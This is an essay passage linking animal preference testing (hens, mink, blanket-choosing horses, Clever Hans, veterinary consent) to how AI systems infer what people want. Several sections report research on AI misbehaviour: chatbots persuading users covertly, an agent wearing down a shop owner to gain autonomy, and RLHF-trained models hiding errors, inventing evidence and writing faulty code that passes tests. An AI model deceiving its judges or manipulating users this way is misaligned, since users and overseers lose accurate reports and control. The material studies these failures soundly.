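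Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Measured as support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could easily be chance.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40 percent of the group never saw a mention of it. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who saw at least one argument by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect on the people they reached is 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation,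 compared with 212 in the open one.

The result is good evidence that a company can't easily shift opinion on a political issue just by adding a discreet instruction to its chatbot. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The result is much weaker evidence about subjects people discuss with an AI all the time. Earlier in the same study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk about social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Those participants' views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and the shift was 0.10 three weeks later. An AI agent that talks to a shop owner about her website every day has many chances to influence how she wants the site to work, or how much she lets the agent do without asking.

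The experiment also tested written instructions rather than training that rewards whatever earns approval. When the researchers ran a reward model on replies to the same messages, it gave the discreet arguments higher scores than the open ones, by 0.41 standard deviations. If that holds more widely, training on approval would favour persuasion that users are less likely to recognise.

### Teaching and manipulation

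Teachers change preferences too. A child who learns to read may come to want books, and a doctor who explains the risks of smoking hopes the patient will want to stop. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people partly form their preferences through interaction, so an AI system often has no finished preference to read. Even the wording of a question can influence the answer. People are more willing to accept a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same.

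This is a good reason to reject a rule that AI systems must never change what people want. Such a rule would forbid tutoring, and an agent could hardly explain a database change to the shop owner without affecting whether she wanted it. But some changes are worse than others, and researchers have proposed several ways to tell them apart.

Carroll and colleagues propose allowing a system to influence a person only if every version of the person it could bring about would be at least as satisfied with that influence as with the system doing nothing. This rule protects Bob, because his original self objects to conspiracy theories. It would also stop an assistant from helping a smoker quit if the smoker hated the process enough, even if the later non-smoker would be grateful. When a person's possible selves disagree strongly, the rule may allow no influence. Carroll and colleagues accept this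 and suggest that developers should then consider whether to build the system at all.

Kanwal and Tran give more weight to whether people endorse the change on reflection. Endorsement alone is too weak a test, because Bob the conspiracy theorist endorses his new beliefs, and most of the Claude users who had apparently adopted false beliefs endorsed theirs. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want changes in values to rest on good evidence and to stay within limits that guard against manipulation.

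Sharma and colleagues ask whether a person's beliefs are accurate and whether their judgements and actions are true to their own values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would destroy a forest. An AI could mislead them by calling the forest scrubland, or it could describe it correctly and still pressure them into caring less about it. An outsider can check the description, but has no comparable way to check whether the new attitude is really the person's own. Regret is a useful sign when it appears, as when users said of messages they had sent that "it wasn't me". But a lack of regret proves little, because someone who has been thoroughly misled has no reason to regret anything.

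Openness is another plausible place to draw the line. A person who knows that a chatbot is arguing for something can discount what it says or leave, and hidden persuasion takes that chance away. Yet in the basic income experiment, people recognised the open conversation as persuasion and it still moved them far more than the hidden kind. Openness alone therefore doesn't make influence harmless, particularly if many of the claims are false. An agent should probably have to be both open and accurate when it tries to change anyone's mind, though it could still mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention.

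The example of Bella and Max suggests a further check, though applying it to people is an inference. Suppose the shop owner used to approve every change to her website but, after a year of the agent's reassurances, lets it make most changes alone. She may have learned that the agent is reliable, or it may have worn her down. If the agent then breaks the checkout and she takes back control, she has kept her ability to refuse, as Bella did. If she leaves the settings as they are, she may be more like Max. The check works only for failures she can see, and only after the damage is done.

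Developers can act earlier by leaving the owner's decisions about how much freedom to give the agent out of its training data, so that persuading her to give it more freedom would earn it no direct reward. They could also ask her at the start what she would want to keep control of, and compare that with what she says a year later. If the two answers differed, the developers would know which conversations to read, though the difference wouldn't prove manipulation, because she may have had good reasons to change her mind.

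## Checking that a signal reflects a preference

A hen that walks into the larger of two cages may want more room, or she may just have a habit of turning left. To tell which, researchers swap the cages, repeat the choice, make the hen work to reach the cage she chooses, and check other signs of her welfare. People who judge an AI system's work need similar checks, and so does a system that tries to learn what they want from their ratings and approvals.

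### Asking the same question more than once

In *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025) offered six rhesus macaques two bottles at a time for 15 minutes. Each bottle held banana juice, grape juice, water, salt water or bitter quinine, which made ten possible pairs. The researchers tested each pair twice and swapped the bottles' positions the second time, because a monkey that always drinks on the left could otherwise seem to prefer whichever liquid was there.

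A monkey's choice between two bottles doesn't show how much it likes either one. A monkey that chooses salt water over quinine may want neither. An even split between two options is also ambiguous. Pfefferle and colleagues describe mice that had strongly preferred almond milk to apple juice in earlier tests. In a T-shaped maze with a drink at the end of each arm, the mice went to both arms equally often and rarely drank anything. They may just have been exploring. A researcher who had seen only the maze results could have concluded that the mice didn't care which drink they got.

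Repetition helps separate a preference from a whim. *The Gordon Memorial Lecture* (Nicol, 2023) describes an experiment in which hens chose between environments with different places to forage, perch and nest. When offered the same pair six times, a hen usually picked the same environment at least five times. A hen choosing at random would do so about 22 percent of the time, so this result from one bird is weak evidence. It is much more convincing when many birds choose this consistently across several pairs. The most consistent hens also chose fastest.

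The hens' choices were mostly logical too. A hen that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and the hens followed this rule more often than chance would predict. But a hen choosing at random would still follow it three-quarters of the time, because the three choices can come out in eight ways and only two of them break the rule.

A consistent answer may still reflect what the animal is used to. Dawkins (1977), in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, found that hens offered a battery cage and an outdoor run clearly preferred the run, but that their earlier experience strongly influenced the choice. Researchers can reduce this problem by letting animals try each option before choosing. Pfefferle and colleagues gave their mice 24 hours with each liquid before the mice had to choose.

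### What a mink will pay for a swim

Researchers can find out how much an animal wants something by making it work to get it. In an experiment described in *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) gave 16 farm-raised mink a standard cage connected to seven other compartments. One had a shallow pool, and others had a box of hay, toys, a plastic tunnel or nothing. A mink had to push open a door to get into a compartment, and the researchers gradually made the doors heavier.

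The European Food Safety Authority (2025), in *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, reports that the doors weighed up to 3 kilograms, although an early draft by Mason and colleagues lists weights only up to 1.25 kilograms. Food was behind a door of its own, so the researchers could compare everything else with something a mink can't do without. They also blocked some compartments for 24 hours and measured the stress hormone cortisol in the urine of 14 of the mink:

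| Resource | Heaviest door the mink pushed, on average | Cortisol when the mink couldn't get in |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 2,062 g | Rose 50 percent |
| Pool | 2,000 g | Rose 34 percent |
| Box of hay | Between the pool and the tunnel | Did not rise |
| Plastic tunnel | 1,312 g | Not tested |
| Toys | 1,281 g | Not tested |

The mink would push almost as much weight for a swim as for a meal. Milius reports in *Consumer survey* that, over the whole experiment, the mink pushed 17 percent more weight to reach the pool than to reach the hay, their second favourite.

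Mason and colleagues also measured how quickly visits fell as the doors got heavier. They calculated this rate, which economists call the price elasticity of demand, as the change in the logarithm of visits divided by the change in the logarithm of the door's weight. If doubling the weight cuts visits from 20 a day to 10, the elasticity is −1. If it cuts them only to 18, the elasticity is about −0.15. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* explains that a higher price has little effect on demand for necessities and a large effect on demand for luxuries, and in Mason's study demand for the pool fell least.

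How hard an animal works for something is an imperfect measure of how much it wants it. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* points out that an animal with little else to do may enjoy pressing a lever for its own sake. Animals also adapt when access takes more effort. When the doors got heavier, the mink visited less often but stayed longer, so counting visits alone would have understated how much they wanted to be there.

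The time an animal spends with something does not show how much the animal wants it. The European Food Safety Authority describes young mink in large enclosures that spent only about nine minutes a day in or beside the water. A person may spend no longer than that in the shower and still mind very much when the water is off.

The cortisol results are valuable because hormone measurements and door-pushing tests are prone to different errors. If the mink had pushed the doors only because pushing was fun, losing the pool should not have stressed them more than losing the hay. However, the mink that became most active without the pool also had the largest rises in cortisol, so part of the increase may reflect movement rather than distress. These mink had also used a pool before, unlike mink on ordinary farms. The authority cites a study in which mink that had grown up with a water bowl and then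 lost it behaved more abnormally than mink that had never had one.

In one later experiment, mink worked as hard for a running wheel as for water. Two later studies found that access to water made no difference to repetitive behaviour such as pacing, while two others found that it reduced such behaviour. In one of those two, mink with water spent 10 percent of their active time on repetitive behaviour, compared with 29 percent for mink without it. The original experiment is good evidence that mink who know about a pool want to use it, but it is less certain that all farm mink suffer without one.

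Hens' behaviour and physiology mostly agree with their choices. Nicol reports that hens in environments they prefer are calmer when people handle them, preen more, shake their heads less and show less physiological stress. A test of how optimistic the hens were did not clearly match their preferences. Nicol judges other measures against the hens' choices, so the mismatch counts against the optimism test. Someone who trusted that test more could count the mismatch against choice as a measure instead.

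### Observers who see what they expect

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. As *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* explains, he was watching the people around him, who unintentionally changed their posture and expressions slightly as he got near the right number. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered this by having people ask questions they couldn't answer themselves, which Hans usually got wrong.

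Handlers influence working dogs in the same way. A handler who expects to find drugs in one corner of a room may linger there, and the dog may notice. Letting the dog off the leash reduces this influence but doesn't remove it. A trainer who hopes a dog will rest its chin on the towel could reveal that hope just as clearly by leaning forward.

Expectations can also change how people treat an animal. In the early 1960s the psychologist Robert Rosenthal gave students rats to train. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* describes how he told some students that their rats came from a clever strain and others that theirs came from a dull one, but had picked all the rats at random from one colony. Every group that believed it had clever rats got better results. The students may have handled the "clever" rats more patiently or counted their results more generously.

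Even when people only watch, their mistakes tend to favour what they expect. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* cites several psychological studies in which two-thirds of recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis, compared with the roughly half expected without bias. The risk is greatest when the behaviour is poorly defined or hard to see, and when the observer wants a particular result. All of these conditions can apply to an owner deciding whether her dog minds having its nails clipped.

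Dog owners also pay little attention to the dog itself when they judge its mood. Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne of Arizona State University ran two experiments on how people read dogs' emotions (ASU News, *Think you understand your dog?*, 2025). Molinaro filmed her father with his dog, Oliver (Science News, *You might be reading your dog's moods wrong*). When viewers saw Oliver's reaction together with a vacuum cleaner, they thought he was agitated. They took the same reaction for joy when it appeared with a leash (Kinship, *People Are Not Really Great at Reading Dogs' Emotions, New Study Says*).

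The study was small, and guessing a dog's feelings from the situation can be reasonable, since many dogs do dislike vacuum cleaners. But an owner who guesses this way learns nothing from the dog, so if she expects him to enjoy a bath, she will think he is enjoying it even when he isn't.

Blind scoring is the usual remedy. One person films the dog and crops out the bath, the leash or the vacuum cleaner. Another scores the clips in random order, without knowing what was happening or what result the researchers hope for. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* explains that such methods greatly reduce the effect of expectations.

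Expectations don't always distort the scores. *Repeatability of flatfish reflex impairment assessments* showed people the same video clip twice, once with a false label that overstated the fish's time out of water by 15 or 30 minutes. Most viewers expected time out of water to weaken the reflexes, but the false label did not make them score the fish lower.

A test can catch the kind of error people made about Clever Hans only if the person asking the question doesn't know the right answer. Blind scoring alone would not have exposed it, because a stranger watching a film of the horse would have counted the taps correctly and concluded that he could add.

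### Horses that were too hot or too cold

The trainers who taught Norwegian horses to ask for blankets knew what each symbol meant and could see the weather, so their horses might have been following cues, as Hans did. Mejdell and colleagues therefore tested the symbols when the sensible answer was obvious, using a procedure described in *Researchers Try to Answer the Question To Blanket or Not to Blanket* (Nadeau, 2022). For the heat test, the trainers left a thick blanket on a horse until it was hot. For the cold test, on another day, they kept it outside without a blanket in rain or chilly weather until it stood tensely with its tail tucked in. In both tests, they then offered the horse the symbol boards.

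The first round of these tests showed little about what the horses preferred. A horse could choose only between "blanket on" and "blanket off", and it had earned carrots for touching whichever one would change its situation, so a horse in a blanket had learned to touch "blanket off" whatever the weather. The trainers repeated the tests after adding the "no change" symbol. A hot horse could now choose to keep its blanket on, so touching "blanket off" was much better evidence that it wanted the blanket removed.

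With three symbols, the sensible answer depended on both the weather and what the horse was wearing:

| | Warm, sunny day | Cold, wet and windy day |
|---|---|---|
| Horse wearing a blanket | "Blanket off" | "No change" |
| Horse without a blanket | "No change" | "Blanket on" |

A horse that always touched "no change" would be right in only two of the four cases, and so would a horse that always asked for a change. Horse Illustrated's *Horses Learn to Communicate Blanket Preferences with Symbols* describes a young horse, Blue, who asked for a change every time and seemed to enjoy making people work. The trainers gave him extra practice in the heat and cold until he understood that he would have to live with the result. He may also have been doing what the early training had taught him, when only a change earned a carrot. On a warm day, a trainer who saw him ask to have his blanket removed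 could easily have thought that Blue understood the question.

The other horses' choices changed with the weather. On two sunny days at 20 to 23 °C, all 22 horses tested chose to be without a blanket. The ten wearing one touched "blanket off", and the other 12 touched "no change". On a cool day with wind and steady rain, 20 of the 22 chose to have a blanket. The remaining two asked for one later, when it was colder and sleet was falling.

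A larger set of tests gives more detail. Mejdell, Jørgensen and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of weather conditions on the preference in horses*, analysed 355 choices at temperatures from −16 to 23 °C. They used the same kind of formula that reward models use to turn scores into the chance of a judge's choice. For a typical horse wearing a blanket on a dry, cloudy day, with the temperature t in degrees Celsius and the wind v in metres per second, the chance of keeping the blanket on is about

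1 / (1 + e^−(1.03 − 0.171t + 0.231v)).

In still air at 6 °C, the horse is equally likely to keep the blanket or ask to have it off. The temperature at which the two choices are equally likely rises to about 17 °C in a wind of 8 metres per second and falls to about −2 °C on a calm, sunny day.

The effect of the sun is especially good evidence that the horses were reporting how they felt. All four horses tested on a cloudy day at −1 °C kept their blankets on, but four of the six tested on a sunny day at −5 °C asked to have theirs removed. A handler going by temperature alone would have expected the reverse. Boing Boing (2016) quotes the researchers' account of horses that called out or ran towards the trainers before their turn. When the trainers let some of them choose early, these horses asked to have their blankets off and were sweaty underneath.

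The horses may still have been responding to cues from their handlers. In the final tests, a horse got a carrot whichever board it touched, so it had little to gain from guessing what the handler wanted. But a horse that had spent days learning to please a trainer might guess anyway. A stricter test would use a handler who didn't know what the symbols meant.

The horses also tended to leave things as they were. Horses without a blanket were equally likely to choose one or go without at −2 °C, while horses already wearing one were equally likely to keep it or have it removed at 6 °C. Between those temperatures, horses in both groups mostly kept what they had. They may have been comfortable either way, and horses that usually went without a blanket may have been more used to the cold. Software users also leave settings alone for similar reasons. A developer who wants to know whether people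 like a setting could switch it off for some new users and see how many turn it on.

These checks show what a horse wants at that moment, which may not be what is best for it. EarthSky's *How to ask a horse what it wants* says the researchers caution that a horse's health and breed matter too, and that wearing a blanket for a long time can cause skin problems.

### Judges who cannot see what the AI did

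A horse soon feels whether someone has taken its blanket off, but a shop owner may not notice for months that an AI agent has lost some of her orders. Suppose the agent moves her orders to a new database, loses the ones from 2019, and reports success. She sees this week's orders on the screen and rates the work as highly as she would if none were missing.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a judge rates what she thinks happened. If she sees o and the real outcome s is worth R(s) to her, her rating is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of

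P(s | o) × R(s).

Here P(s | o) is how likely she thinks outcome s is, given what she saw. In an example with invented numbers, a complete move is worth 10 to the owner and one that loses orders is worth −10. The agent fails 30 percent of the time, and each failure produces an error message that the agent can show or hide. When the owner sees no error, she is 95 percent sure that the move was complete, so her rating is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9.

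An agent that shows its errors scores 9 in 70 percent of cases and −10 in the rest, averaging 3.3, while one that hides them always scores 9. Training therefore favours hiding errors, even though both agents lose orders equally often. This is still true if the owner becomes suspicious. If she is only 70 percent sure that a clean screen is accurate, she gives it 4, so the agent that hides its errors averages 4 and the honest one averages −0.2.

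Lang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training on such ratings must produce a system that makes its work look better than it is, wastes effort on making a good impression, or does both. Developers can sometimes correct for this if they know exactly what the judge could see and what she believed. In other cases, different preferences would lead to the same ratings, so no calculation can tell them apart and the judge has to see more.

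Experiments with people support this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right. After training, the models convinced people more often that their answers were right, but didn't get better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often for the questions and 18 points more often for the programs.

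The models had learned, for example, to pick out or invent evidence for a wrong answer, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try. Clever Hans had likewise learned what satisfied his audience instead of how to add. The models were small by present standards and the judges were in a hurry, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current systems mislead people. But people often judge in a hurry, and a more capable model could be better at convincing them.

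Asking more judges doesn't solve this. Giving a hen the same choice repeatedly helps because her random mistakes cancel out. But if a thousand people look at the same screen and none can see the missing orders, their average rating is as wrong as one person's.

A better check, adapted from the heat and cold tests, is to give reviewers some work with planted faults, so that developers know the right answer in advance. Applying this method to people is an inference. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 percent of planted faults and never rejects good work. If 100 of every 1,000 real changes are faulty, she approves 900 good changes and 40 faulty ones, so about 4 percent of what she approves is faulty. A reviewer who approves everything resembles Blue on a warm day, because she is right about 900 of the 1,000 changes without checking any of them. The method measures only how well reviewers catch the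 kinds of fault that developers thought to plant, and developers must remove those faults before anyone uses the work.

### Telling an AI what one wants, or showing it

People can also tell an AI system what they want before it starts, or let it learn from choices they have already made. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight and gets one with an extremely long layover. She wouldn't have chosen that flight herself, but she didn't think to rule out long layovers.

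Their experiment compared instructions with choices. Each of 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a guaranteed sum or an 80 percent chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar lotteries. One agent received a person's instructions and another received the 13 choices, with both using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. The participants then made 13 new choices, and the researchers counted how many each agent had predicted. The agents' choices could determine a participant's bonus, so people had a reason to write good instructions.

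| What the AI knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65 percent |
| The person's own instructions | 71 percent |
| The person's 13 choices | 74 percent |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73 percent |

The advantage of choices over instructions was statistically significant but small, less than half a question in 13. Two choices were enough to match the written instructions, as long as the questions were not too easy. Instructions written by an AI worked nearly as well as the choices themselves, so text can evidently carry the information, but people found it hard to write down.

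The agents were less accurate for people whose choices broke the standard theory of rational choice under risk. For example, some people prefer a certain sum to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger sum to a 25 percent chance of the smaller. The second choice only cuts both chances to a quarter of what they were, which the theory says should make no difference. Each inconsistency of this general kind went with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with choices. Few people could describe such a pattern in their own behaviour, but it shows up in their choices.

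The experiment probably makes choices look more informative than they are, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. Past choices don't show what someone wants in a situation that has never come up. The shop owner's agent could watch her for a year without learning that it must not delete anything until her accountant has looked at the records, but she could tell it that in one sentence. It is also unclear how good 74 percent is, because the participants never answered exactly the same question twice and nobody knows how often they would have given the same answer. A repeated test like the one with the hens would have shown how much room for improvement there was.

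Instructions and choices can also conflict. The two agents disagreed on about a quarter of the questions. When Ellis and Huang gave a Claude agent both kinds of information, it followed the instructions in 67 percent of these cases, while an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49 percent. For lotteries, the better guide is whichever predicts more accurately. But if the instruction is a refusal, the agent should follow it whatever the person's past choices suggest.

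### Whether the person can tell

People may misjudge whether an AI system has read their preferences correctly. The lottery experiment measured both the agents' accuracy and people's ability to judge it. Participants chose which of two agents should decide for them, one that had their instructions or one that had their choices. Among participants for whom one agent did better, only 56 percent picked that agent, which is not significantly more than chance. Most picked an agent they believed was at least as good as the other, but those beliefs were often wrong.

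They had little evidence to go on, because they decided before either agent had predicted anything. People might do much better with a track record. The shop owner's agent could write down what it expects her to decide, keep the prediction hidden until she has answered, and then show her how often it has been right. Hiding the prediction matters for the same reason as blind scoring, since she might otherwise just agree with it. If the agent has correctly predicted 45 of her last 50 decisions, she has some grounds for trusting it with the next one, provided that it is similar and she understood the earlier ones.

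An animal has no such help. A minipig can learn from experience that lifting its snout ends the session, but it can't check the trainer's notes and find that she has mistaken fear for calm. People can ask someone else to look or use tools. The shop owner can run a program that counts her orders before and after the move, even if she can't read code. If there were 8,412 before and 8,397 after, she knows that 15 are missing, even if the agent's report is reassuring.

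### What a proof checker can check

Mathematics has the most powerful tool of this kind: proofs that a computer can check. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers written by an unreleased model because of a sign error. About 45 percent of the papers in the collection came with computer-checkable proofs, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026).

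Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof. A small program then checks that every step follows from the ones before it by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how persuasive it sounds or whether any human could follow it, so readers can know that a proof is correct even if they could never have found it themselves. The judges of the faulty programs had no such check and could see only whether an answer looked right.

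The reader has to check that the theorem in Lean is the one she cares about. If someone leaves out a condition or defines a term oddly, Lean may accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. But reading one statement is usually far easier than checking hundreds of pages of argument.

A computer can check a proof because a proof is correct if it follows from written rules, and those rules don't change during the check. Preferences have no such checker because nobody has a complete statement of what a person wants. The shop owner is the only authority on what they want, but they may not have thought about the question yet and may answer differently depending on how the agent asks. Offering more choices, asking more questions and observing for longer all provide better evidence, but a program still has nothing fixed to compare the agent's interpretation with.

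Once the owner has stated part of what she wants, a program can check that part. It can confirm that the agent deleted no orders, kept the checkout open and sent no data to another company. Such checks are most useful for firm limits, which people can often state more easily than their tastes. But the checks are only as good as the statement. If she asks the agent to keep every order but forgets to mention the customers' notes, the check will pass even if the agent deletes the notes.

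## Decisions the animal or person does not understand

A cat can show that it doesn't want a needle in its leg, but it can't weigh the needle against a disease it might catch next year. Repeating the offer or swapping the options may confirm that the cat dislikes needles, but it won't show what the cat would choose if it knew about the disease. An animal can also agree to something without understanding the consequences. In *What Would Miffy Do?*, the ethicist Monique Janssens imagines chimpanzees that willingly do simple tasks for treats, not knowing that the researchers will kill them afterwards to study their brains.

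Somebody else has to make many of the decisions that matter most to an animal. People who rely on experts or AI systems are sometimes in a similar position.

### What vets do when a dog refuses

A vet whose patient won't cooperate can wait, sedate it or hold it down. *In their own words* (Nakonechny, Schroeder and Stellato, 2026) reports interviews with 17 vets in Canada and the United States about how they examine dogs. One vet said that with a frightened dog they first work out how much they can learn just by looking, then consider a second visit with a sedative. In an emergency, this vet would consider sedating the dog on the spot. Fifteen of the 17 used sedation for dogs that were, or that they expected to be, very fearful or aggressive. However, sedation can hide the pain or limp that the vet is looking for. Some vets also offered "happy visits", at which the dog got treats and play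 but no examination, and said that four to six of these could make a dog less reactive.

A vet's decision to stop and reschedule a fearful dog's visit can depend on how busy the clinic is. One vet admitted to continuing when time was short if the dog was only freezing, but sedated aggressive dogs to protect the staff. A dog that freezes may be just as afraid as one that growls, but on such days only the growl changes what the vet does. Another vet refused to have technicians overpower a dog, partly because it would then be terrified of the clinic whenever it needed urgent care. An owner who has to return and pay again might suspect the vet of greed.

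Nakonechny, Cisneros and colleagues surveyed 691 veterinary staff for *Handling techniques and risk factors reported by veterinary professionals during dog examinations* (2025). When a dog struggled, 69 percent let go and tried again once it was calm. The rest were evenly split between tightening their grip and using a more restrictive hold or tool. For fearful dogs, 73 percent used sedation at least sometimes, and 64 percent at least sometimes laid the dog on its side and held its legs. Riemer and colleagues report that dogs held this firmly try harder to escape than dogs held lightly. The staff reported their own behavior, and most had a certificate in low-stress handling, so the average clinic may use more force.

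### Whom the owner's consent protects

Before any of this, the vet normally asks the owner for permission, which is called proxy consent. The form looks much like the one a hospital patient signs. Ashall, Millar and Hobson-West (2017), in *Informed Consent in Veterinary Medicine*, point out that both kinds of consent require information, understanding and a free choice, but have different purposes. In 1914 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled that a surgeon who operates without the patient's consent commits an assault, whereas a vet who operates on a dog without the owner's consent violates the owner's property rights. The owner's signature protects the dog's financial or emotional value to the owner and gives the dog itself no protection.

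Ashall and colleagues illustrate this with the philosopher Bernard Rollin's remark that a vet may see one client who wants a healthy dog killed and another who won't consider euthanasia for a dying animal in pain. Both clients may be well informed and free to choose, so their decisions are valid. The vet can decline to kill the healthy dog but can do little for the dying animal against its owner's wishes, except contact the authorities. In an emergency, however, UK vets must act in the animal's interests even without the owner's consent or payment.

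Like animal owners, parents consent for patients who can't decide for themselves, and the British Veterinary Association has compared vets to paediatricians. Ashall and colleagues reply that the comparison works only if an owner's consent has the same limits as a parent's. A doctor may not act against a child's interests just because a parent permits it, and a court may have to decide on a risky procedure even when the parents agree to it.

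Gray, Fox and Hobson-West (2018), in *Reconciling Autonomy and Beneficence in Treatment Decision-Making for Companion Animal Patients*, think that children's medicine is still the closest comparison to veterinary medicine, because both involve a professional, a patient and a third person who decides. They list several differences. A child has legal rights, and UK courts can settle a dispute between doctors and parents. No civil court can order an owner to follow a vet's advice, although an owner who lets an animal suffer may face prosecution. The owner also pays, so the animal's treatment depends on what the owner can afford.

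*Informed Consent in Decision-Making in Pediatric Practice*, a 2016 report in *Pediatrics*, recommends giving children more say as they mature. A dog will never be able to understand why it had its operation. Doctors also have more ways to acknowledge a child's refusal. The paediatrician William Bartholome held that they should always ask a child's permission, and apologise if they go ahead against the child's wishes, according to *Pediatricians told child assent is an important, moral obligation* in Lincoln Daily News. When a dog objects, people are more likely to train or sedate it than to change the plan.

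Gray and colleagues propose a middle way. If several treatments are equally good for the animal, as with some operations for a torn knee ligament, the owner should choose among them on cost or convenience. If one is clearly better for the animal, the vet should try to steer the owner towards it, within what the owner can afford. In their example, a cat with an overactive thyroid hates taking pills, so the vet and owner might rule out daily tablets for life and choose another treatment. The cat's dislike of pills affects the decision even though the cat doesn't understand its illness.

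### Asking what the animal would want

Janssens goes further in *What Would Miffy Do?* by proposing to combine informed consent by a proxy with the animal's assent where possible and attention to its dissent. The proxy should ask what this animal would do if it fully understood the request. She thinks assent and dissent are not enough alone, because a trained animal's trust in its keeper makes it easier to betray, and an untrained animal may fight a vet who is trying to save its life.

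The ideal proxy would be independent and know both the species and the individual animal. Few people meet all three conditions, so Janssens suggests that several proxies could decide together. She applies the method to an experiment that needs a hundred rabbits to find a vaccine against a rabbit disease. She thinks a rabbit called Miffy might agree if the risk were low, the procedures few and the rest of her life long and peaceful. Miffy would probably refuse if the researchers planned to kill her at the end, as they do with most laboratory animals.

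Guesses like this can easily reflect the proxy's views more than the animal's. Janssens discusses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who imagined her cat's view of being neutered. Nussbaum thought the cat would probably like to have kittens, but that repeated pregnancies are exhausting and the kittens might end up in a shelter. She concluded that she could imagine the cat consenting, though the concern about conditions in shelters must have been her own. Janssens wonders whether a male cat would agree, and notes that nobody knows whether a cat experiences the urge to mate as a pleasure or a burden.

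Researchers can check a guess about what a person wants by asking the person, which they can't do with a cat. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies, mostly about life-saving treatment. Each patient said what they would want in an imagined situation, and the proxy separately tried to predict the answer. A systematic review cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* found that proxies were right 68 percent of the time. Proxies chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin.

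Even a high accuracy score can mislead when nearly everyone wants the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and proxies considered treatments for a stroke. Proxies were right 96 percent of the time about whether the patient would want a standard clot-dissolving drug, but always answering yes would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. Only one of the five patients who would have refused the drug had a proxy who predicted it. When asked whether the patient would join an unfamiliar type of clinical trial, proxies were right about half the time, no better than chance.

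Talking beforehand may help proxies judge what a patient would want, though the evidence conflicts. *I Wish I Knew* reports that earlier conversations about end-of-life care may not make proxies significantly more accurate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two small studies from the 1990s that did find a benefit. Proxies were more accurate in one study if they had discussed the patient's preferences, and in the other if they had listened to the patient talk about their values.

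These proxies shared a language with the patients and had often known them for decades. Someone guessing what a rabbit would want has neither advantage and cannot find out how often their guesses are wrong.

### The argument for overriding a refusal

A dog whose stomach has twisted can die within hours, and it may fight the people trying to get it onto the operating table. Hardly anyone thinks that the vet should respect its refusal. The reasoning can be set out in five premises:

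1. The dog isn't competent to decide about this operation.
2. The operation will do far more good than the force will do harm.
3. Waiting would lose most of that good.
4. The vet is a good judge of all this.
5. The vet has no personal interest in the answer.

If all five are true, the vet may operate. They are fairly safe assumptions for a twisted stomach, but people use the same argument in much weaker cases.

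**Competence.** It would be fairer to judge competence by the same standard whether a patient accepts or refuses treatment, because someone who understands too little to refuse also understands too little to consent. *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry* reports interviews in which Swedish psychiatrists instead tended to regard psychiatric patients as competent if they accepted treatment and incompetent if they rejected it. That reasoning would invalidate every refusal. *Ethical and Legal Considerations in the Refusal of Antipsychotic Treatment During Pregnancy* warns that even a patient's incompetence doesn't authorise every treatment a clinician thinks beneficial, and that the clinician must still consider less restrictive options.

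**The size of the benefit.** Force is harmful in itself and can destroy trust, and psychiatrists in *Ethical deliberations about involuntary treatment* give both as reasons against treating patients involuntarily. The patient may also value the result differently from the doctor. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which most seriously ill patients considered incontinence, or needing a breathing tube to live, as bad as death or worse. A doctor who counted only survival would overestimate the benefit to such patients.

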